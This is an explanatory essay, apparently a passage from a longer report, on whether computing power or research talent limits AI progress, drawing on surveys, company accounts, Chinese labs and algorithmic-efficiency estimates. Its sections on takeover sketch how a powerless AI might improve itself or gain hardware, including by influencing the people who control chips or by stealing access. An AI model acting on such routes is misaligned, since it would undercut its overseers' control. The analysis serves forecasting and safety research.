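# Compute or talent: which limits AI progress, and what the answer means for takeover by AI systems that start without power

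## What does it mean to say that compute or talent limits AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when developers use more computing power, or "compute", and when researchers find better methods for using it. Compute means specialised chips and the time for which they run. People who study AI disagree about whether compute or the talent that produces new methods is scarcer. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the predominant view in policy debates is that compute will be the key bottleneck, which would make it a convenient policy tool for governments. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with risks from AI, suspected instead that AI is mainly a software problem and will need new insight more than faster chips.

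The disagreement matters for industrial policy. It also matters for predicting what a capable AI system could do if it had no computers, money or legal rights of its own. Such a system might be able to make itself much more capable just by thinking, or it might first need more chips, all of which belong to somebody else.

### Where each input enters

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that building and running one requires extensive data, specialised labour and large-scale computational resources. Acquiring all this from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

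The work starts when a researcher suspects that a different network structure, cleaner training text or a new way of rewarding correct answers would give a better model. Thought alone seldom settles whether the idea works, so the researcher trains small models with and without the change and compares them. Once the developer has chosen its methods, it begins the final training run, which can occupy many chips for months. The developer then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training, to make it useful for tasks such as holding a conversation or reasoning through a long problem. When people use the model, every answer takes chip time as well.

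Chips do three jobs. Training compute is used to produce a finished model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, either before the final training run or apart from it. Economists often call this "research compute" or "experimental compute". Inference compute is used to run a model that already exists. It affects quality as well as cost, since many models give better answers when they can work through more intermediate steps. The same chip can often do any of these jobs, so a company with a fixed stock has to take chips from one job to give them to another.

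Research labour is the thinking that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Favaro and Clark think that, for now, people keep an advantage in taste and judgement: seeing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Innovative talent here means that scarce part of research labour: the ability to find and choose ideas that advance the field. A company could have a thousand programmers who implement any suggestion within a day and still lack anyone who knows which suggestions are worth implementing.

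The contrast between compute and talent gets less tidy once AI systems do research, because an AI researcher is a program and runs on inference compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. They write total research labour as

L = H + AK/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is inference compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and c sets how much compute a copy of the system needs. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 copies and then finds a way to run each copy on half the compute. It now has 2,000 copies and has bought nothing. So chips can turn into research labour, and good ideas can make the same chips yield more of it.

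That saving is an example of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold.

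Some progress in software does not fit such a measure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count nearly everything other than the hardware as software, including training algorithms, techniques for getting good data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. They separate gains in efficiency from gains in capability, where a new system does things that older ones did badly or not at all. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, for conversation and giving it a simple interface, and it is hard to say how much progress that was. Eth and Davidson also admit that the two kinds of gain are hard to separate, because a developer who learns to train with less compute can use the compute saved to train a larger model, which will tend to have new abilities.

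Data is a third input, and a shortage of it could hold up progress even with plenty of chips and ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI developers have relied heavily on internet text and expert demonstrations. In mathematics and coding, they have more recently used model-generated data and automatic checks on whether an attempt succeeded. In biology, the feedback may have to come from the physical world, where it is slower and costs more. Data is only partly a separate input, because generating and checking it takes compute and devising the methods takes talent. Chan and colleagues also list waiting time as a possible limit, because a long training run delays the next generation of models no matter how many researchers are available.

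### Three questions behind one word

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits progress, so adding more of the others helps little. People who argue about the bottleneck in AI are often answering different questions. Some are asking what an individual researcher lacks today, and others what produced past progress. The question most directly relevant to self-improving AI is what would limit progress if AI systems made research labour abundant.

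A bakery with one oven and three bakers shows how the answers can differ. The bakers may say they are short of hands, because the oven stands half empty while they shape the loaves. Yet better recipes may explain most of the shop's growth in sales over the past ten years, since a dough that bakes in half the time doubles what an oven can produce. If a hundred skilled bakers then arrived and worked for free, the shop would have plenty of hands, and the oven would limit how much it could bake.

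The hundred bakers might still get around the limit by looking for doughs that bake even faster, but each new recipe needs a test bake, which takes up oven time. They could test on rolls instead of full loaves, but that helps only to the extent that a roll predicts how a loaf will bake. AI researchers have the same problem when they test an idea on a small model and hope it holds for a large one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) passed on an early warning about this from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, who said that experiments on artificial neural nets may mislead badly when the nets have too few components.

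Surveys can show what individual researchers lack, and CSET has surveyed more than 400 of them in universities and companies. The answers depend on where a researcher works. A doctoral student may have ideas but no chips, while an engineer at a large company may have plenty of compute but no colleague with time to help. Something that helps one researcher may also do little for the field. A scientist who gets twice the compute may simply publish a discovery before her rivals do, when the field would have had it at about the same time anyway.

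Researchers try to divide the credit for past AI progress between more compute and better methods, but even a perfect division would not show what would have happened if one of the inputs had stopped growing. The credit seems easy to assign in some cases. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2. It had broadly the same design but far more compute and data, and it could write working computer code, whereas GPT-2 largely produced incoherent text. But compute, research staff and ideas all grew over the same years, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

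The question about abundant research labour is what happens if the number of capable researchers multiplies while the supply of chips stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu set out the main objection to expecting rapid progress in this case. Research needs both thinking and experiments, and if extra thinking is of little use without extra experiments, the gains fade when compute for experiments runs short. They also give the reply that more thinking can go into designing and selecting experiments, so that each discovery needs less compute. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and its value for AI research is disputed.

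Research labour can also be abundant while innovative talent stays scarce. If AI systems could do everything in a laboratory except judge which ideas are promising, the few people with good judgement might become the bottleneck. Favaro and Clark report a similar shift at Anthropic, where human review of code became a new bottleneck when AI systems began to write much more of the code.

An answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence about the others unless something connects them. Even if every researcher in a survey asked for more colleagues, compute could still be a hard limit a year later, once software was doing those colleagues' work. If they all asked for chips instead, a large enough workforce might still find a way to make progress without more chips.

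### The intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that AI could speed up its own development comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations of the passage omit.

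Good's argument depends on design, but he also considered hardware from the start. He thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In the 1962 essay, people teach a machine how it is built and then ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". Making a machine more economical means getting more out of its parts, which is close to what algorithmic progress means now, while making it larger requires someone to supply more parts. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's word "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if a shortage of some input interrupts the process.

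Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The looser definition is the useful one here, because a system can become dangerous without its capabilities approaching infinity.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because software improves, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this from two others, in which AI systems design better chips or, with robots, build more of them. Software is the fastest of the three feedback loops, because training a new model takes months and building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*,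 had already described an AI system that reinvests its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first", although in his scenario it might also buy or steal access to much more hardware. Whether progress on fixed hardware would speed up or fade depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Chips could also be moved from serving customers to running experiments without adding to the stock, but that decision belongs to the owner.

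### An AI system that owns nothing

An initially powerless AI system starts with no hardware, money, legal standing or authority of its own. A company or a government owns the chips it runs on and decides how many it gets and for what work. The term covers systems of any capability. Even a system that was the best AI researcher in the world would need someone's permission to run an experiment.

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. This is narrower than loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A program that copied itself across poorly secured servers might fit that definition without gaining control over humanity's future. Takeover also differs from people seizing power with AI systems that obey them, which Chan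 and colleagues treat as a separate danger.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within a few months or years, society would by default have no time to prepare for threats such as takeover. According to the paper, the best objection to the prospect of such rapid progress is that a shortage of compute might slow it down. The inference for an AI system that starts without power is that, if ideas are the scarce input, it could improve itself quickly by thinking, on hardware that its owners already let it use. If compute is the scarce input, the system would first have to obtain more hardware or influence the people who control that hardware.

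## Which input do researchers and AI companies find scarce?

In the summer of 2022, CSET asked several hundred AI researchers what their projects ran short of, and most put people and data ahead of chips. Yet the leading AI companies spend several times as much on compute as on staff, while also offering individual researchers enormous sums. Laboratories in China provide something closer to a test of which input limits progress, because they have many able researchers but, under US export controls, far fewer chips than their American rivals.

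### The CSET survey

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe in *Resource Democratization* how they ran the survey, which CSET had first presented in a 2023 report for policymakers. They began with 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. Such a list consists mostly of academics, so they added 3,894 people in industry, whom they found through employers and job titles on LinkedIn. Fewer than 2% of the people on the two lists responded, with 410 completing the survey and 123 answering part of it. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

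Each respondent picked the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. More respondents gave talent this rating than compute even though, for two-thirds of respondents, the project was also the most compute-intensive they had worked on.

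Those ratings did not force anyone to choose between inputs, so Gelles and colleagues also asked people what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Roughly a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The hiring group includes both professors who needed somebody to write code and those who needed a colleague with better ideas, so the result reflects demand for research labour, and only partly for innovative talent.

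The survey also asked how shortages had affected respondents' projects over the past two years. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Lack of data was also the most common reason for revising projects, but lack of compute and lack of researchers led to revisions about equally often. Lack of compute had led 76% of respondents to revise projects at least sometimes, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. A compute shortage probably shrinks a project more often than it ends it, since someone with too few chips can train a smaller model, while someone without the dataset may have nothing to train on.

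Respondents gave compute more credit for progress in the field as a whole. When asked about the past decade of AI progress, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven it, the highest figure for any of five factors. For the next decade, that figure fell to 40%, while the figure for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%. The other three factors changed less. Data went from 47% to 44%, greater support for AI projects from 33% to 42%, and the number of researchers from 32% to 35%. Respondents therefore gave the number of researchers less credit than compute, even though hiring was the most common first choice for their own projects. They expected better algorithms to matter more in the next decade, but adding researchers may or may not produce them.

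Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had paid much less for compute on their largest projects but reported about as many GPU-hours (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI research runs on). They paid less partly because they more often use machines that their university already owns, and because cloud companies give them discounts. But Gelles and colleagues accept that academics may also be using slower chips, which do less computation per GPU-hour. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access over the past two years, but they were not significantly more worried about the next ten years.

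Heavy users of compute were the exception. Respondents whose largest projects had used more GPU-hours worried more about having enough compute in future, and had changed plans more often because they lacked it. Academics with the highest usage worried most. Heavy users were also more likely to make compute their first budget priority.

Researchers choose their field partly by what they have the resources to do, which is probably the main reason for the survey's headline result. Gelles and Kinoshita said in a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, that academics without much compute had already settled into subfields and projects that need little. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who gave up on large models years ago will not report a shortage of chips, and a question about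 rejected projects misses projects that nobody proposed. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could provide that would be useful, more people chose compute (268) than technical staff (148), although grants, which can be spent on anything, came first with 325.

### Who the survey left out

The survey closed some months before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the spending boom that followed. It also reached few people who did frontier work, even by the standards of 2022. So few respondents chose the top two answers on compute use, 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours and more than 500,000, that Gelles and colleagues had to merge them for analysis. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of those ranges amount to about 86 million chip-hours, more than 170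 times the 500,000 GPU-hour threshold for the survey's top answer.

Researchers may also overrate the importance of researchers. In its summary of the findings, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin repeats CSET's caution about self-interest and self-importance among the respondents, who invent algorithms and predicted that algorithms would matter more. The wording of a question can also bias answers toward compute. Gelles and colleagues mention an earlier survey, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in which most experts thought unlimited compute would speed up AI progress by at least 50%, but nobody asked them what unlimited talent would do.

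These points don't undermine the survey's findings about the researchers it sampled. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute constrains progress towards more general models, and say that this affects a small minority of researchers. That minority may matter little for university funding, but it includes almost everyone who matters for the prospect of AI that improves itself, because the systems in question come from a handful of companies that use more compute than all but a few of the respondents had ever used.

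### Where the companies' money goes

Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares three companies with usable accounts: Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and all other expenses combined.

Newer figures for Anthropic come from its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports personnel costs of $4.8 billion over the same months. The Chinese figures below come from Epoch AI's reading of the documents MiniMax and Z.ai published for their own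 listings in January 2026.

| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Compute per dollar of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.90 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $180 million | $48 million | $3.75 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $192 million | $72 million | $2.67 |

The gap between Anthropic's spending on compute and on staff is widening. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Staff cost $1.7 billion in that quarter, slightly less than in the quarter before. The workforce has also grown quickly, though more slowly than compute, from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

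Much of this compute serves customers, which has little to do with research. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. This remainder is a little under twice what Anthropic spent on all its staff in those six months, including sales, recruiting and accounting staff. OpenAI, with around a billion users to serve, divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

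Companies use only a small part of their research compute to train the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For a roughly comparable year, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models the companies never released. The final runs' share of computation, as opposed to spending, is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than long training runs do. The MiniMax figure also depends on a guess about the company's video model, and would drop to around 12% without that guess.

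Despite those uncertainties, developers seem to spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. This makes it hard to treat compute and ideas as competing explanations for progress, because most of the chips are used to test ideas, and someone better at predicting which ideas would fail could need many fewer chips.

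### Pay

Companies have offered large sums to people who might have that sense. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Their counterparts at the Chinese developer DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, or about half as much after adjusting for the cost of living.

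Paying staff in shares makes it harder to compare spending on talent with spending on chips. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values the options and share awards of Anthropic's staff at $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each employee, at a price of $83 a share. The average option lets its holder buy at $2.91, so the total mostly reflects how far the price has risen since the options were granted and is a poor guide to what Anthropic thought it had to offer staff.

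But the ordinary accounts understate staff costs, because Anthropic did not record any expense for one large class of share awards until its shares were listed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports $23.7 billion of such costs still to come, over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that adds about $11 billion a year to staff costs. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on staff. Counting the awards as pay lowers that ratio to a little over two, so compute is still the larger expense.

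### Why both can be expensive at once

Chips and good researchers raise each other's value. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending on research compute at a rate of about $12 billion a year. A researcher whose judgement saved 1% of that, by steering colleagues away from experiments that would fail, would be worth about $120 million a year to the company. At MiniMax, the same 1% would come to less than $2 million. On this reasoning, a nine-figure offer partly reflects how many chips the bidder has. The same reasoning may help explain why DeepSeek pays its junior researchers less, though local wages and competition must also matter.

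A hired researcher may also know what a rival has already tried. If roughly nine-tenths of research compute goes on things other than the final run, a reliable account of what worked elsewhere could spare the new employer a lot of testing. So a high offer can pay for someone else's results as much as for the ability to produce new ones. Only that ability is innovative talent as defined earlier, and nobody has found a way to tell how much of an offer pays for each.

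Companies that spend more on chips mainly get more chips, while those that spend more on star researchers mainly pay each one more. This is because bidding for the same few dozen people doesn't increase their number, at least for some years, whereas chip makers can respond to demand by making more. Broadcom, which makes Google's specialised chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

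Chips have also been hard to get, so talent is not necessarily the harder shortage. Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could serve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) suggests that money was not the immediate obstacle. The main difficulty is timing, because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for anything it needs sooner.

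The statement in the filing is about customers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers were short of chips. But the company runs its compute as one pool, so every chip used in an experiment could have been earning money instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. It still kept about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use, even though it was turning demand away. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic values additional research compute highly. It is weaker evidence about the value of additional researchers, since Anthropic was also hiring as fast as almost anyone.

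Spending shares alone cannot show whether compute or labour is the bottleneck, though economists sometimes use them to set the weights of the two in models of AI growth. Suppose two laboratories each spend $400 million a year on chips and $100 million on researchers, so their spending shares are the same. In the first, each researcher needs a fixed set of chips. A hundred extra researchers, even unpaid, would have no chips to test their ideas on, so output would not change. In the second, extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips by designing more informative experiments. If output there responds to each input in proportion to its share of the budget, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%, and doubling the chips multiplies it by 2^0.8, an increase of about 74%.

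The table above shows the same difficulty in practice. Anthropic spends about $3.90 on compute for each dollar of staff costs, and has about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. MiniMax is based in China, where companies cannot freely buy the best chips, yet it spends $3.75 on compute for each dollar of staff costs. If this ratio measured scarcity, the two companies' figures should differ much more.

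### Chinese laboratories as a test

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has plenty of AI researchers, so its companies are the closest real-world example of AI labs that have talent but too few chips.

China's shortage of compute is severe. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI piece from November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

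Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, lacks the fast memory that such chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's main problem will have started to shift from a shortage of memory to the weakness of its chips. Chinese chips also run on software that Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western hardware when they can get it. The Council on Foreign Relations, which supports keeping the export controls, argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

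Yet Chinese models are not far behind. Most of the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from China. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on December 3, 2026. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

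A rough calculation shows that this lag is short. *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes a compute gap of about ten to one between frontier laboratories and most of their Chinese and open-weight competitors. Spending on compute is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If capability depended only on the compute budget, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' budget would trail them by 20 to 25 months. The actual lag is shorter partly because the follower has today's methods and cheaper chips, which the leaders did not have two years ago. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from talent.

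DeepSeek's researchers devised a way to compress what a model must hold in memory as it writes, and a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, that needs less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the company trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had used for its own first reasoning model, o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. A shortage of chips can itself push people to find such savings. An untried method that fails also wastes less compute when the training run is small.

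*Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that laboratories with little compute can make up for it with better ideas. Many of the most important innovations came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. These include modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to its size and compute. This suggests that compute helps produce new ideas, but those companies could also hire the best people. The essay also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese companies may therefore be short of top talent as well as chips, which would make them a weaker test of whether talent can make up for scarce compute.

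Copying is a bigger problem for the test. A laboratory can train its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that these exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. The companies whose models are copied may earn quite a lot of money from the practice. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including laboratories that train on its models' answers.

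How much compute this saves is uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of tasks and much larger on narrow ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on the same problems, but only 33.8% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5%. Knowledge and breadth are harder to pass on than skill at one kind of problem. A laboratory that wants its model to reason well across many settings still has to do a good deal of trial-and-error training itself.

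A Chinese laboratory that uses distillation trains on answers from a model that an American company spent billions on chips to make. If the laboratory narrows the gap this way, it is relying on the American company's compute, so its short lag is poor evidence that clever people can do without compute. Ideas that spread through papers, gossip and job changes raise the same doubt, although they flow in both directions.

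Copying has not removed the need for experiments, though. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company which learns from the frontier could skip much of the exploratory work and put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, which fits this reasoning, but Z.ai's is about the same. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they cannot settle the question. Both Chinese companies still spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release.

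Chinese laboratories also use more compute than China's own chips provide. Some of it comes from smuggled hardware, and some from Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely.

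That forecast is closer to the right experiment than anything else in the Chinese record, because it concerns the same researchers working with fewer chips. But it is second-hand, and a company in Moonshot's position has reason to complain. The meaning of a doubled wait also depends on how much of its compute Moonshot rents abroad. If it rents half, a doubled wait is what one would expect from researchers who could do nothing to make up for the loss. If it rents three-quarters, the wait would quadruple unless the researchers compensated, so a doubling would suggest that good researchers can get much more out of their chips.

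## How much of past progress came from computing power and how much from new ideas?

The Chinese evidence covers a few companies over a few years. Researchers have used the longer history of language models to estimate how much of the improvement since about 2012 came from more compute and how much from better methods. The standard estimate is that compute contributed somewhat more. But estimates of the gains from better methods vary widely, and some of those gains are available only to developers who also have more compute.

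### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Larger training runs produce better models fairly regularly, so researchers can plot performance against training compute for the models of one period and fit a curve. If a later model gets the same score with less compute, they credit the difference to algorithmic progress. This method measures the effect of new ideas only indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to how economists estimate technological progress, as the part of growth that other inputs don't explain.

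Effective compute combines both sources of progress in one measure. It is the compute a developer uses, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2022 with 100 units of compute, and by 2024 better methods reach the same score with 25 units, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If the developer uses 1,000 units in 2024, its effective compute is 4,000 units, because the 2022 methods would have needed that much to produce an equally good model.

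In this example, effective compute has grown 40-fold, with a factor of ten from chips and a factor of four from methods. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually calculate each one's share by counting doublings. Chips supplied 3.3 of the 5.3 doublings, or 62%, and methods supplied the other 38%.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early measurement of algorithmic progress, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It also cited a 2013 review by Grace of older fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

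### Estimates for language models

Most later work on language models starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the performance at predicting text from Wikipedia or an older collection, the Penn Treebank. A model's error at this task, called its loss, falls as the model and its training data grow:

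L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that Ho and colleagues fitted to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To account for better methods, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage every year, and chose the growth rates that best fit the record. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year.

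This rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Growth in compute accounts for 20 of the 34 doublings in effective compute, or 58%. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor reduced the loss, and attributed 60% to 95% of the reduction to compute. Compute's share rose over time. Larger models and datasets account for about 59% of the improvement between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, but for about 93% between an early language model of 2018 and GPT-3.

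Ho and colleagues were cautious about the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They had no pair of models that showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some recent innovations might do little for small models.

Newer estimates of the gain are mostly higher but no more precise. Ho collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate a threefold gain each year and Scher about sixteenfold, and the error ranges across all the studies run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a fourfold gain each year when it used Meta's LLaMA 2 models as the reference, with a range from no progress to tenfold. Ho's own best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

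The data are thin because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon get top marks on any one test. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill pointed out that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho concedes that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Such an error would carry over into estimates of the returns to research. A simpler comparison partly supports the middle of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad academic exam, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

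### The cost of running a model

These figures concern training. The cost of running a finished model has fallen faster than most of them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

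Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these influences by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It found that algorithmic efficiency then accounted for a gain of about threefold a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

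Efficiency in training and efficiency in running can even move in opposite directions. Training a small model on far more text than would make the best use of its training compute wastes some of that compute, but the small model takes less compute to run. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models were worth a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some tests, but they use more compute for each answer.

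The difference matters for AI systems that do research, because more efficient running lets a laboratory use more copies of its current system on the same chips, while more efficient training lets it build a better successor. A 13-fold fall in the price of an answer doesn't mean that a laboratory can train its next model for a thirteenth of the cost.

### Gains that grow with scale

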